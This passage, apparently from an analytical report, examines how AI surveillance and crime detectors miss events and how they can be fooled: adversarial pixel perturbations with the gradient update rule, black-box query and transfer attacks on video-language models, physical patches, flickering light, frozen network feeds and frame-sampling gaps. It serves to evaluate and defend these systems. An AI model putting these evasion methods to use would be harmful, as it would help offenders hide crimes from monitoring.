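With the plain human wording, the model was nearly always right when it raised an alarm, but it missed at least 92% of abnormal clips. Naming the activities greatly raised recall. Yao and colleagues conclude that the model could see the events but lacked guidance on what to look for. That's plausible, but the list may also have just made the model more likely to raise an alarm, since precision on ShanghaiTech usually fell as recall rose. Even the best setting missed 47% of abnormal clips. The list also gave the model an advantage that a street camera lacks, because it came from the dataset's creators and so named the kinds of event in the test.

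The wording of the instruction mattered almost as much as the list. The best instruction on ShanghaiTech, a medium-length one written by a version of ChatGPT, had a recall of 53.3%. A longer instruction written by the same version, with the same list and clip length, had a recall of 8.9%. The medium-length instruction did badly on CHAD (last row of the table), so an operator who tunes the wording on one set of cameras can't assume that it will work on another.

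The precision figures would not hold on a live feed either, because abnormal clips are more common in a test set. If they make up 40% of the ShanghaiTech clips, a recall of 53.3% and a precision of 81.2% imply that the model wrongly flags about 8% of normal clips. On a quiet camera, that is roughly 100 false alarms an hour, nearly all of which could be avoided only by lowering recall.

All these figures come from one small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, so they don't show the limits of larger or newer models. But the four open models tested by Benschop and colleagues were also sensitive to what the prompt contained. On UCF-Crime, adding four example images with descriptions raised the share of videos that NVILA-8B classified correctly from 27% to 45% (averaged over classes). It also raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 18% and lowered AUC, which measures how well the model separates abnormal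 footage from normal, from 79% to 67%. But Qwen2.5-VL improved slightly on all three measures, so adding examples doesn't always involve this trade-off.

The same group's accuracy figures for the fight dataset RWF-2000 conceal large differences in missed fights. Because accuracy here is the average of the accuracy on fights and the accuracy on normal clips, the share of missed fights follows from accuracy A and false-alarm rate F:

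missed fights = 2 − 2A − F

For VideoLLaMA-3, that is 2 − 1.665 − 0.085 = 0.25. Benschop and colleagues also ran the test with a privacy filter that replaces each person's whole body with a computer-generated one.

| Model | False alarms | Missed fights | False alarms with filter | Missed fights with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 20.5% | 7% | 27.5% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 24.5% | 11% | 35.5% | 13% |
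| NVILA-8B | 14.0% | 21% | 21.5% | 32% |
| VideoLLaMA-3 | 8.5% | 25% | 2.0% | 49% |

Without the privacy filter, the four models' accuracy differed by only four points, but the share of fights they missed ranged from 7% to 25%. The filter hurt VideoLLaMA-3 most, which missed almost half the fights with the filter on, although its false-alarm rate fell to 2%. One cause may be that the filter generates the same person slightly differently from frame to frame, which disturbs the movement a model needs to detect. Blurring only faces reduced accuracy less than the filter did for three of the four models. A city that adds a privacy filter therefore needs to retest the detector with the filter running.

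### Theft and other small clues

Fights are among the easier events for these models. On the wider range of crimes in UCF-Crime, none of the four models labelled the activity correctly in more than 45% of videos under any prompt. A model that mislabels an event has not necessarily missed it, but the difference suggests that good results on fights are weak evidence of how well a system would detect theft.

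Mo and colleagues provide indirect evidence about which crimes are hard to see. Letting Anom-π request extra frames raised AUC by 13.3 points for stealing but by only 3.1 for road accidents. This suggests that the first view contained much less of the necessary evidence for stealing. A theft may consist of one hand movement lasting less than a second, while a collision changes a large part of the picture and leaves stopped or damaged vehicles behind. Because these figures are gains and not final scores, they don't show how often the detector misses either event.

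A model can detect a clue and still miss the event. In one street scene from Mo and colleagues, a comparison model that could not request frames detected a car's broken window but treated it as a minor disturbance and classed the clip as normal. Anom-π examined more frames around the car, checked the preceding footage and identified a riot. But in low-quality scenes, Anom-π may keep requesting frames that don't settle the question, and if it focuses too closely on one moment it may stop too early. On UCF-Crime, it changed its working hypothesis in only a fifth of the clips for which it requested frames.

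### Alerts that come too late

A detector that flags only the second half of every fight may have quite a good frame-level AUC, although its alerts always come late. In another example from Mo and colleagues, an argument on a beach turns into a struggle in shallow water. The comparison model misses the start of the fight and flags only the last few frames.

In *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention*, Cui, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including a newer commercial one, for both misses and delays. They fed each model video as if it were live, usually at one frame per second, and prompted it at every step to either respond or stay silent. One task uses UCF-Crime videos with manually corrected start and end times for the crimes. The model must warn once criminal or suspicious behaviour becomes detectable.

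OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna scored best on this task but gave no response during 37% of the annotated crime periods. When it did respond, the typical delay was 9.6 seconds. A deployed system would also take time to pass the alert on, and YUTELA took roughly 7 to 15 seconds from camera to alert. If these delays added up, an operator would learn of a crime 16 to 25 seconds after it became detectable, and many street robberies may be over by then.

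The delay figures exclude crimes that drew no response, so a model that rarely responds can still look fast. GLM-4.1V had a typical delay of one second, the shortest of all, but gave no response in 94% of the crime periods. VideoChat3, which its developers trained for live video, gave no response in 88% and took 31 seconds when it did respond. Cui and colleagues suspect that training on live video includes too many examples of silence relative to useful responses.

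More frames per second did not reliably help. JoyAI-VL-Interaction, another of the models trained for live video, scored 43 out of 100 on crime at one frame per second and 24 at two. Access to earlier footage made more of a difference, as the model scored only 12 when given just the latest frame. This is a problem for cameras that record continuously, because no model can keep every earlier frame. GPT-5.6-Luna kept the latest 16 in this test. Two of the models also did worse on longer videos and on events that came later in a video.

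These results are better evidence about current models than the Gemini study is, but they probably don't show how well the best possible system would do. Cui and colleagues tested only one commercial model, using a general-purpose set-up not tuned for crime. However, UCF-Crime has been public since 2018, so some of the models may have seen its videos in training, which would inflate their results.

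### New cameras, darkness and crowds

Abdulaziz and Bondarev's results suggest that a threshold suited to one camera may be too high for another. For example, if a new camera's darker picture lowers every score by 0.2, a fight that would have scored 0.6 scores 0.4, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 misses it.

Setting a separate threshold for each camera would help, and normal footage is plentiful enough to measure each camera's false alarms. Measuring each camera's recall is much harder. In the hypothetical city with two incidents a day across 1,000 cameras, the average camera records one every 500 days. The city could pool results from many cameras, but one camera could then miss every incident without noticeably changing the pooled figure.

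Better picture quality doesn't necessarily prevent missed events. CHAD has a higher resolution and frame rate than ShanghaiTech, but Gemini's best F1 was 0.48 on CHAD and 0.64 on ShanghaiTech. The two datasets also differ in their scenes and events, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of picture quality. Yao and colleagues list crowding, blocked views and people who appear small in the picture among the difficulties of real surveillance footage, and note that models working directly on pixels are sensitive to changes in lighting. Their experiment doesn't vary these factors separately, so it can't show how many misses each one causes.

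Darkness can hide an event, as it did with the burglar that Sultani and colleagues' model missed. People in a crowd block the camera's view of one another, so a model that works from body joints may lose track of the relevant person. At YUTELA's slowest processing rate of 3 frames per second, a punch lasting half a second would have appeared in only one or two frames.

Police body cameras combine several of these problems with constant movement. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026) describes a study in which AI models failed in one out of four cases to identify basic details such as whether an officer had handcuffed someone or drawn a gun. Olga Russakovsky, the computer scientist who led the work, attributes this to training on staged, clear and well-lit video. Princeton Engineering describes real bodycam footage as "grainy, blurry and fast-moving".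 *BodyCam-VQA* (Gupta, Alex and colleagues, 2026), which has co-authors from the body camera manufacturer Axon, also finds that current models often overlook important evidence and details of how officers and suspects interact.

The miss rate of one case in four comes from body-camera footage and should not be applied to street cameras. A body camera moves with the officer and is often very close to the action, whereas CCTV is usually fixed and distant. The purpose can also differ. *EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, 2026) presents a bodycam benchmark intended to help develop models that search large archives for events that people should review. A later search with a better model can find events the first one missed, but by then it is too late to send help.

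## Changing pixel values to lower the score

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to pixel values that deliberately lowers a detector's scores, as darkness, crowds and badly worded questions can do by accident. Researchers often use perturbations to test how well video models resist attack, because they can control the exact size of the change and repeat the test on any dataset.

The strictest tests are white-box attacks, in which the tester has the whole model, including its weights. Nafez and colleagues accept that such attacks are less common in practice but value them as a stress test. Few real attackers will know that much about a detector, so a white-box result shows how badly it can fail but is little help in estimating how often it will.

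### How the attack works

A white-box attack uses the same mathematics as training. Training calculates how the output would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly, then adjusts the weights. The attack keeps the weights fixed and does the calculation for the pixels instead. If brightening a pixel would raise the anomaly score, the gradient for that pixel is positive, so an attack that aims to lower the score darkens it.

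The perturbation budget limits how much an attack can change each pixel value. In 8-bit video, the brightness of each colour in each pixel is a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers write the budget as a fraction of 255. With a budget of 8/255, a value of 100 can change to anything from 92 to 108. The budget doesn't limit how many values change, so an attack can alter every value in every frame.

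Nafez and colleagues adapted a standard method called projected gradient descent. Their attack tries to reverse the detector's ranking by lowering the scores of abnormal frames and raising those of normal ones. Each step updates the video V as follows:

V_new = V + Y · α · sign(∇S)

S is the anomaly score, and ∇S is its gradient with respect to the pixel values. The sign function reduces the gradient for each pixel value to its direction, +1 or −1. α is the size of the step. Y is +1 for a normal frame and −1 for an abnormal one. If a step takes a pixel value outside the budget, the attack moves it back to the nearest permitted value.

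Suppose a pixel value in an abnormal frame is 100, its gradient is positive, the step is 0.1 and the budget is 0.5. The value falls to 99.9, then 99.8, and reaches 99.5 after five steps. A sixth step would take it to 99.4, so the attack returns it to 99.5. The gradient can turn negative because every other pixel is changing too, and the value then moves back up. This is why many small steps usually work better than one large one, and Nafez and colleagues used 1,000 steps.

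The attacker also has to know which frames are abnormal, which the testers learned from the dataset's labels. People hiding their own crime would know this too, but only as it happened.

### How tiny changes add up

A toy model shows how changes this small could matter. It multiplies every pixel value x (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) by a weight w, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total z into a score:

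z = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A clip of 16 colour frames, each 224 by 224 pixels, holds 16 × 224 × 224 × 3 = 2,408,448 values. To lower z as far as possible with a budget of ε, the attack reduces every value that has a positive weight by ε and increases every value that has a negative weight by ε. Each change then lowers z by ε|wᵢ|, and the total fall is:

ε × number of values × mean |w|

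With a mean absolute weight of 0.001 and a budget of 0.5/255, z falls by about 4.7. Each change lowers z by only about two millionths, but the reductions add up. If z was 2, the score falls from 0.88 to 0.06. If the clip were a single frame, z would fall by only 0.3 and the score would still be 0.85.

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If all the weights were equally large, z would typically move by about 0.003, which would leave the score at 0.88. A detector can therefore work well despite ordinary camera noise and still fail when someone chooses the changes to lower the score.

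The difference between 16 frames and one depends on the assumption that the weights stay the same size as the clip gets longer. A model that averaged its results over 16 frames would in effect divide each weight by 16, and the total fall would be 0.3 again. Real networks also aren't linear. The effect of changing one pixel depends on the values of the others, so an attacker can't simply add up the effects. The toy model explains how a detector could be this sensitive, but a particular detector has to be tested to find out whether it is.

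### Results for crime detectors

Nafez and colleagues attacked several detectors without special defences, changing each pixel value by at most half of one brightness step (0.5/255). The table shows the detectors' AUC on UCF-Crime.

| Detector | Unaltered video | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| RTFM | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| TEVAD | 84.9% | 0.0% |
| MGFN | 84.3% | 11.8% |
| UMIL | 86.8% | 4.7% |
| UR-DMU | 86.8% | 6.7% |
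| VadCLIP | 88.0% | 8.2% |
| Holmes-VAU | 88.9% | 14.2% |
| LAVAD | 80.3% | 18.7% |

To save computation, Nafez and colleagues used only half of the UCF-Crime test videos, 75 normal and 75 abnormal. A sample that small is a poor basis for ranking the detectors, but its size matters less when every AUC falls by more than 60 points. The first six detectors, which all learn from whole-video labels, also scored below 13% under attack on every other dataset they were tested on.

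Holmes-VAU and LAVAD needed a different attack because they describe the video in words. The researchers changed the pixels to make a false description more likely. For abnormal videos, the target was a statement that everything was normal, and for normal videos, it was a report of a collision between two cars. LAVAD scores only the description, so it cannot detect that the description is false.

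The two systems kept a slightly higher AUC than the other six, and Nafez and colleagues regard them as somewhat more robust. But the attack on them targeted a fixed sentence instead of the anomaly score, so the results aren't directly comparable. The researchers also attribute Holmes-VAU's greater weakness to its larger input, since it processes 12 frames together. That would fit the toy model, but the two systems also use different image encoders and language models, either of which could also explain the result.

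### Why an AUC near zero is not a miss rate

AUC depends only on how abnormal frames rank against normal ones, and the attack alters both, so an AUC of 7.3% doesn't mean that the detector misses about 93% of crimes. The invented scores below show how far AUC and missed events can diverge. In each row, all the abnormal frames have the same score, as do all the normal ones, and the threshold is 0.5.

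| Attack | Abnormal frames | Normal frames | AUC | Abnormal frames missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.1 | 100% | None | None |
| On all frames | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0% | None | Every normal frame |
| On abnormal frames only | 0.2 | 0.1 | 100% | All | None |

In the second row, the AUC is zero, but the detector still flags every abnormal frame. In the third row, it flags nothing despite a perfect AUC. The third row is closer to what someone hiding a crime would want, because raising the scores of normal frames, as in the second row, would only draw attention to the camera.

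An AUC of zero means that every normal frame scores higher than every abnormal one. The ranking is then useless, because no threshold can flag an abnormal frame without also flagging all the normal ones. But the AUC figures from Nafez and colleagues don't show how many crimes a detector would miss. To find that out, a tester would have to alter only the abnormal footage and measure recall at the threshold in use.

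The same problem also affects their experiment comparing attacks on each frame's score with attacks on a single score for the whole video. The model uses its highest frame score as the video's score. On MSAD, a surveillance dataset with many scenes, its AUC within abnormal videos was 68.5% without an attack. With a budget of 2/255, the attack on the video's score reduced this to 48.6%, and the attack on each frame's score reduced it to 0.6%. Nafez and colleagues conclude that attacks on the whole-video score are weak.

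These results are weak if the aim is to reverse the ranking. But a model that gave every frame the same low score would have an AUC of 50% and would never raise an alert. An attack that lowers the highest score in a video targets the number that triggers an alert, so it may hide crimes better than its AUC suggests. The published figures don't show whether it does, because they don't include the scores.

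### How other video classifiers compare

Plinskiy and colleagues compared many more models, though none was a crime detector. They attacked 19 video classifiers on 100 clips of everyday actions from the Kinetics-400 dataset, with a budget of 8/255, 16 times that of the UCF-Crime tests. The attacks were targeted, meaning they were designed to make the model give one particular wrong answer. They were also adaptive, meaning they were designed to take any defence into account, although these models had none.

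The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified clips on which the attack then worked. It was above 60% for 15 of the 19 models. The table includes the most and least resistant models.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered clips | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniFormerV2 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 27.0% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 84.1% | 66.0% | 28.6% |
| TAdaFormer | 80.0% | 49.5% | 40.4% |
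| TSM | 63.1% | 54.9% | 28.5% |
| R(2+1)D | 47.0% | 76.9% | 10.8% |

TSM, a design from 2019, is 24 points less accurate than UniFormerV2 on unaltered clips but slightly more accurate under attack.

Plinskiy and colleagues suggest that resistance depends mainly on how a model combines evidence from different frames, and less on its size or its accuracy on unaltered clips. TAdaFormer adapts how it combines frames to each video, which may be why it did best. However, the models differ in many other ways, and the sample is small. TAdaFormer classified about 80 clips correctly, so the five-point gap between its success rate and TSM's is about four clips.

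Average success rates of 60% or 70% also hide large differences between attacks. Plinskiy and colleagues give separate results for seven attacks, averaged over all models. Without a defence, five succeeded on 87.5% to 93.0% of clips, while the other two succeeded on only 9.6% and 12.6%. An attacker would choose one that works, so the results for the strongest attacks are a better guide to the risk than the averages.

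### Attacks that only see the output

An attacker without the model's weights can't calculate the gradient but may be able to estimate it by sending the model slightly altered versions of a video and comparing the outputs. If brightening one area raises the score and darkening it lowers the score, the gradient there is positive. Each version sent is called a query. Testing 2.4 million pixel values one at a time would take millions of queries for a single step of the attack, so research between 2019 and 2021 concentrated on needing fewer queries.

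Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, presented what they believed was the first black-box attack on video models. Their attacker sees only the model's top answer and its probability. The attack starts with perturbations calculated on public image models, then uses queries to correct them patch by patch, with 64 patches per frame. It can change each pixel value by up to 5% of the pixel range, or about 13/255.

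Jiang and colleagues tested two models on three datasets of human actions. Making a model give any wrong answer took an average of 197 to 3,642 queries, depending on the model and dataset, and the attack succeeded on every video. Making it give a particular wrong answer took about 34,000 to 84,000 queries on average and worked on 93% to 100% of videos.

It isn't clear which of these figures is more relevant to crime detection. A detector that outputs only "normal" or "abnormal" can be wrong about a crime in only one way, which might suggest the lower figure. But an action classifier chooses between dozens or hundreds of actions, and its wrong answer may be very close to the right one, such as a similar sport. Making a detector classify a fight as an ordinary street scene could require a bigger change.

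Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019) later reduced the search further in *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* by changing only the most important frames and the most prominent regions within them. This cut the number of queries by more than 28% when any wrong answer counted as success.

Li, Aich and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Black Box Video Classifiers*, used a single frame of random noise and moved and resized it from one video frame to the next. For the 16-frame clip in the toy model, this would cut the number of values to search from 2,408,448 to 150,576. With a budget of 10/255, the attack fooled one classifier on every clip in a dataset of hand gestures, after an average of 521 queries. Against another classifier, on a dataset of human actions, it succeeded on 76% of clips and needed an average of nearly 18,000 queries.

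These classifiers are old, and none of the footage came from surveillance cameras. Nafez and colleagues ran query-based attacks only on their own defended crime detector, so their results don't show how many queries an undefended detector would withstand.

All of these attacks need the model's output for each altered video. A closed system on a city's own network doesn't show its scores to the people on camera, which makes repeated queries difficult. This protection is weaker if the same software is sold publicly or offered as a cloud service, because an attacker could then query another copy.

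### Transfer to video-language models

Some attacks need no queries to the target because a perturbation made for one model sometimes works on another, which researchers call transfer. Jiang and colleagues relied on transfer when they started from public image models. In a test on 20 categories of action, this cut the average number of queries from about 107,000 with random perturbations to about 50,000. Transfer matters for crime detection because an attacker might be able to study a detector's publicly available feature extractor without access to the finished detector.

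Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CAVALRY-V*, tested whether perturbations made to mislead one video-language model would also work on others. They trained a network to produce perturbations against InternVL-2.5-1B, a small open model. The training rewarded changes that made the model's correct answers less likely and altered the features from its image encoder. They then used the perturbations, with a budget of 16/255, against seven other models, including the commercial GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0. The test used general questions about videos lasting 30 seconds to six minutes.

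An attacker in this position doesn't know which frames the target model will sample, so the perturbation has to cover all of them. Calculating it separately for each video would take far too long when videos have thousands of frames. The trained network avoids this because it can process a new frame without repeating the calculation.

Zhang and colleagues report that their attack was on average 22.8% better than the best earlier attacks. This figure is relative to those attacks and isn't the share of answers that the attack made wrong. On one reading, if an earlier attack lowered a model's test result by 10 points, the new one would lower it by about 12.

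There are other reasons not to apply the figure directly to crime detection. One of the seven targets belongs to the same InternVL-2.5 family as the model used to prepare the attack, and transfer is likely to be easier within a family. The attack also aimed to make answers worse in general rather than cause a particular mistake. A model that described a robbery as a fight would be wrong, but the operator would still get an alert. Both commercial models are now old, so the experiment is weak evidence about their successors. It does support the narrower conclusion that keeping a model's weights secret doesn't rule out this kind of attack.

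### What half a brightness step means in 8-bit video

An 8-bit frame stores pixel values as whole numbers, so it can't hold a change as small as 0.5/255, the budget in the UCF-Crime tests. If an attack changes 100 to 100.5, saving the frame rounds the value either back to 100, which removes the change, or up to 101, which exceeds the budget. A change this small can exist only where the software holds the pixels as decimal numbers, as it normally does just before they enter the model. Nafez and colleagues don't discuss rounding, so their results are best read as a measure of the model's sensitivity at that point. They don't show that someone could get the same result by saving the altered video and sending it to the detector.

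Rounding doesn't protect a detector from slightly larger changes, though. The smallest change an 8-bit frame can store is one full step, or 1/255, which is still very hard to see. In the toy model, changing half of the values by a full step lowers z by 4.7, the same amount as changing all of them by half a step. Changing all of them by a full step lowers it by 9.4. The tests of other video models used larger budgets, from 8/255 upwards, which allow changes of eight steps or more.

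Resizing may let changes of less than one step reach the model. This is an inference from how resizing works, and none of the tests above measured it. A full HD frame (1,920 by 1,080 pixels) has about 41 pixels for every pixel in a 224 by 224 input. If the software averages those 41 pixels and half of them have changed by one step, the average changes by about half a step. The model would receive that change if the software kept decimals, but not if it rounded to whole numbers.

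Cameras usually compress video before sending it, which discards fine detail, so a perturbation added before compression may not survive intact. A more realistic test would save the attacked video in the format the real system uses, run it through every stage up to the alert, and count the missed events.

### Getting access to the video

All of these attacks work only if the attacker can change the pixel values before they reach the model. People who upload videos to a website can do this easily, and Plinskiy and colleagues mention evading content moderation as a possible motive. A burglar filmed by a street camera would first need access to the camera, the network or the computer that runs the detector.

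Someone with that access could often do something simpler, such as freezing the picture or raising the alert threshold. The advantage of a perturbation is that the picture still looks normal, so nobody has an obvious reason to suspect a fault. But the crime remains visible to anyone watching, so a perturbation helps the attacker mainly when no one is looking at that feed.

An attack on a live camera would also have to keep up with the feed. In tests by Plinskiy and colleagues on a powerful data-centre processor, the average processing time per video ranged from about 2 to 36 seconds, depending on the model. Kinetics-400 clips last about ten seconds, and 11 of the 19 models took longer than that. Those tests used only 20 steps for white-box attacks, while Nafez and colleagues used 1,000. A network trained in advance, like the one Zhang and colleagues built, could be much faster, but the attacker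 would still need access to the video stream.

For most street crime, pixel-level attacks are less of a threat than the fall in AUC from 88% to 8% suggests. They matter more where insiders or intruders could access the video stream, or where a detector accepts footage from outside.

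## Interference through the scene, the camera, the network and the training data

Attackers who can't alter pixel values directly can still change the scene in front of a camera, interfere with the camera or its network connection, or corrupt a model's training footage. Most of these methods are cruder than an adversarial perturbation, and several require no knowledge of the model.

### Hiding places, masks and printed patterns

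A thief can change the scene by turning his back to the camera, standing behind a pillar or waiting until dark. The video is then genuine but lacks the evidence, so tests on dark, crowded or obstructed footage also measure how well the detector handles this kind of evasion.

*Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) mentions the masks often worn in armed robberies, which conceal who the robbers are but not what they are doing. A detector that works from body joints would receive much the same movement data with or without a mask.

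Researchers have also put adversarial patterns on clothing, posters and other objects. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the tiny changes used in pixel-level attacks usually fail in the physical world. Printing loses fine detail, lighting and lenses alter colours, clothing bends as the wearer moves, and a second camera may view the person from a different angle. Physical tests therefore use patterns that people can see.

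Many of these tests try to hide a person from person-detection software. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports success in both digital and physical tests. This matters for systems like YUTELA, which can't score a person's movements if they haven't detected the person.

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) points out that hiding a person in one frame may achieve little if the software finds them again in the next. If a pattern hides someone in 80% of frames, the software still finds them in about six frames of a 30-frame batch. That may be enough to follow the person but too few to judge their movement. The paper also calls for tests at different distances and with different cameras. Some night-time systems combine visible light with thermal imaging, and a pattern that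 works in one may fail in the other.

### Flickering light and action recognition

Tests on action recognition are closer to crime detection, because the model has to judge what a person is doing. In an early physical test, Pony, Naeh and Mannor used flickering light (*Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, 2021). Their perturbation shifts the colour of every pixel in a frame by the same amount, and that amount varies from frame to frame. For a 90-frame clip, it consists of 270 numbers, compared with more than 13 million for a perturbation that treats every pixel separately.

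Pony and colleagues first added the flicker digitally to clips of everyday actions, with full knowledge of the models. When they allowed shifts of up to 20% of the pixel range, a single pattern made the I3D classifier mislabel 93% of the clips. Random flicker of similar strength made it mislabel up to 48%, so about half the effect required no knowledge of the model.

For the physical part of the study, the researchers demonstrated the method in a room with a controllable lamp. In one recording, I3D labelled ironing as drawing while the light flickered. The researchers give no success rate for these recordings, and they acknowledge that people can see the flicker from a pattern designed to work on any scene. The method would probably be weaker outdoors, because one lamp adds little to daylight.

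In *Across Viewpoints and Time*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether one printed pattern could mislead a model in many different videos. They had full access to each model and calculated the pattern from one set of clips. They then added it digitally to objects in other clips, following each object as it moved, turned or passed behind a hand. The table shows how often a correct answer became wrong.

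| Model | Plain black patch | Random pattern | Calculated pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA2-L | 5.6% | 4.9% | 34.7% |
| VideoMAE-B | 10.8% | 1.8% | 17.7% |
| InternVideo2 | 2.9% | 0.3% | 25.7% |
| Average | 6.4% | 2.3% | 26.0% |

The calculated pattern caused some errors, but about three-quarters of the correct answers stayed correct. For VideoMAE-B, it was only seven points more effective than a black patch. Xia and colleagues also filmed printed patterns on real objects and report that these disrupted the models.

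The simulated clips show people handling everyday objects at close range. On a street camera, a pattern on a jacket would usually take up a much smaller part of the picture, and a fight would distort or cover it. Any wrong answer also counted as a success in this test, whereas an offender needs the system to classify the crime as "normal".

### Blocked cameras

Tampering with a camera requires access to it or a clear line of sight to its lens. It leaves the model with a blank or blurred picture, or a view of the wrong place. A model that predicts the next frame would probably give a high anomaly score when the view suddenly changed and low scores afterwards, because an unchanging picture is easy to predict. A system that ignores brief spikes to reduce false alarms could discard the only sign of tampering.

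*FTDMamba* (2026) tests a related fault on a detector for drone video. Blanking 30% of the frames at random reduced performance on one dataset by only 3.5%. Random gaps are a mild test because the neighbouring frames are usually intact. At 30 frames per second, the chance of losing all 15 frames of a particular half-second is 0.3¹⁵, or about one in 70 million, whereas a covered lens removes all of them.

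### Disrupted connections

An attacker can disrupt a camera's connection without knowing the model, seeing the video or altering individual pixels. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks Against Video Anomaly Detection Systems*, Mumcu, Doshi and Yilmaz (2022) studied how this disruption affects the video and the detector's scores. When they interfered with a test camera's wireless connection, the video slowed down, lost resolution or froze. Once the connection recovered, the video ran fast until it caught up.

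The researchers then reproduced these faults in two public datasets, Avenue and ShanghaiTech, and tested three detectors. A disruption of about 17 seconds, made up of slow, frozen and fast video, had the following effects on AUC:

| Detector | Dataset | Undisturbed | Disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future Frame Prediction | Avenue | 85.0% | 68.4% |
| Future Frame Prediction | ShanghaiTech | 72.8% | 55.0% |
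| MNAD | Avenue | 88.5% | 74.0% |
| MOVAD | Avenue | 88.7% | 77.0% |

The test videos are short, so a 17-second disruption takes up a large part of many of them. The same disruption would barely change AUC over a full day of video, but it could still coincide with a crime. AUC also combines missed events and false alarms, which the four faults affect differently.

The reason lies in how two of the detectors, MNAD and Future Frame Prediction, work. Both compare each real frame with a predicted one, using a measure called peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For pixel values between 0 and 1 and a mean squared error e, it is:

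PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1/e)

A frame with a prediction error of 0.001 has a PSNR of 30, and one with an error of 0.01 has a PSNR of 20. A low PSNR means a poor prediction, which the detector treats as a sign of an abnormal event. With a threshold of 25, it would flag the second frame but not the first.

Three of the faults make prediction harder and can cause false alarms. When the video runs fast, people move further between frames than they did in the training footage, and PSNR stays low until the video catches up. Slow video makes PSNR fall and rise repeatedly, perhaps because the picture pauses and then jumps. Low resolution also reduced PSNR, although the AUC of Future Frame Prediction held up well.

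A freeze has the opposite effect. Each frame is identical to the last, so the next one is easy to predict and PSNR remains steady. If a burglary starts during the freeze, the model receives only the picture from before the burglary.

Mumcu and colleagues extended the freeze in one Avenue test video across the part that contained the anomaly, and the drop in PSNR that had revealed the anomaly in the original video disappeared. One video is too few to estimate a miss rate, but the result doesn't depend much on the model, because a detector trained on whole-video labels, or a video-language model, would also receive frozen footage that doesn't show the anomaly.

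The attack hides the event only while the video is frozen. The fast video that follows is likely to raise an alert, but by then the offender may have left, and an operator could easily dismiss the alert as a connection fault. The researchers note that such an attack is almost indistinguishable from ordinary connection problems. A system would be safer if it treated a frozen picture as a fault needing attention instead of relying on the anomaly score alone.

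In another test, the researchers assumed an attacker with access to the video stream who repeats occasional frames too briefly for people to notice. MNAD's AUC fell from 88.5% to as low as 81.9%, and the PSNR of a sample video dropped frequently, which would cause false alarms. This attack requires much more access than disrupting a connection, and it lowered AUC less.

These are laboratory results, so they don't show how often anyone disrupts real cameras. Repeats of the experiment on newer crime detectors are also hard to find. The nearest tests cover other faults or other tasks:

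- *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* (2021) includes lost data packets, transmission errors and changes in frame rate, but it tests general video classifiers.
- *RobustA* (2025) examines anomaly detectors that combine several types of input, using videos from XD-Violence. Corrupted inputs clearly worsened the scores of a standard detector, while a detector designed for such corruption largely kept its performance.

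### Events between the sampled frames

Video-language models can miss an event that the camera recorded and the network delivered intact, because they usually process only some of the frames. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that takes 16 evenly spaced frames from a two-minute video. The frames are eight seconds apart, so a four-second event can fall entirely between two of them.

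For an event of length d and a gap of g between sampled frames, the chance that no frame shows the event is:

P(no frame) = 1 − d/g, when d is shorter than g

In the example, that is 1 − 4/8, or 50%. If the number of frames stays the same, the risk grows with the length of the video. If an investigator searches an hour of footage with a model that takes 32 frames, the frames are about 116 seconds apart, and a 30-second robbery has a 74% chance of appearing in none of them. At one frame per second, the rate that Cui and colleagues usually used for simulated live video, the same robbery would appear in about 30 frames.

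Cao and colleagues inserted violent, criminal or pornographic clips into 200 ordinary videos and asked five open models whether the videos contained such material. The clip replaced four seconds of the video, played in a corner throughout, or covered the whole picture at 50% transparency. The table shows how often each model answered no when the clip showed a crime.

| Model | Four-second clip | Clip in the corner | Transparent clip |
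|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 85% | 95% | 68% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 100% | 74% | 100% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B | 78% | 73% | 61% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 94% | 98% | 84% |
| ShareGPT4Video | 98% | 97% | 95% |

Gaps between frames can't explain the last two columns, because every sampled frame contained part of the clip. Compression inside the model may be one cause. Some models reduce a grid of 14 by 14 image patches to 7 by 7 before the language model receives it. The corner clip covered 4% of the picture, which is about two of the remaining 49 patches. A person far from a street camera may take up even less of the picture.

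The transparent clip filled the picture, so compression is unlikely to explain its results. Cao and colleagues therefore compared LLaVA-Video-7B with its image encoder, the part that turns frames into features. The encoder alone identified harmful videos more often than the full model, which suggests that the language model made poor use of the features it received.

Even when the model correctly reported a crime, its alert could fail to tell an operator where to look. In one video lasting under two minutes, a theft occurred 51 seconds in. The model reported a crime but placed it at 59 minutes and described a woman in a hospital.

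The experiment used only ten clips of each kind of harm, and the five models are now old. The clips were inserted into other videos, whereas a crime in surveillance footage develops within the scene. The results don't provide a miss rate for street cameras, but they are a reason to test whether a model reports brief events and small figures. *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that choosing frames by their relevance to the question cut omissions from roughly 90% to 16.7% with the best method. An adversarial perturbation reversed most of that gain.

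People who upload a video control its length and contents, so they can exploit software that samples only a few frames. Someone in front of a live camera usually doesn't know which frames the software will sample, so on a live feed the gaps between sampled frames mainly cause accidental misses.

### Poisoned and mislabelled training footage

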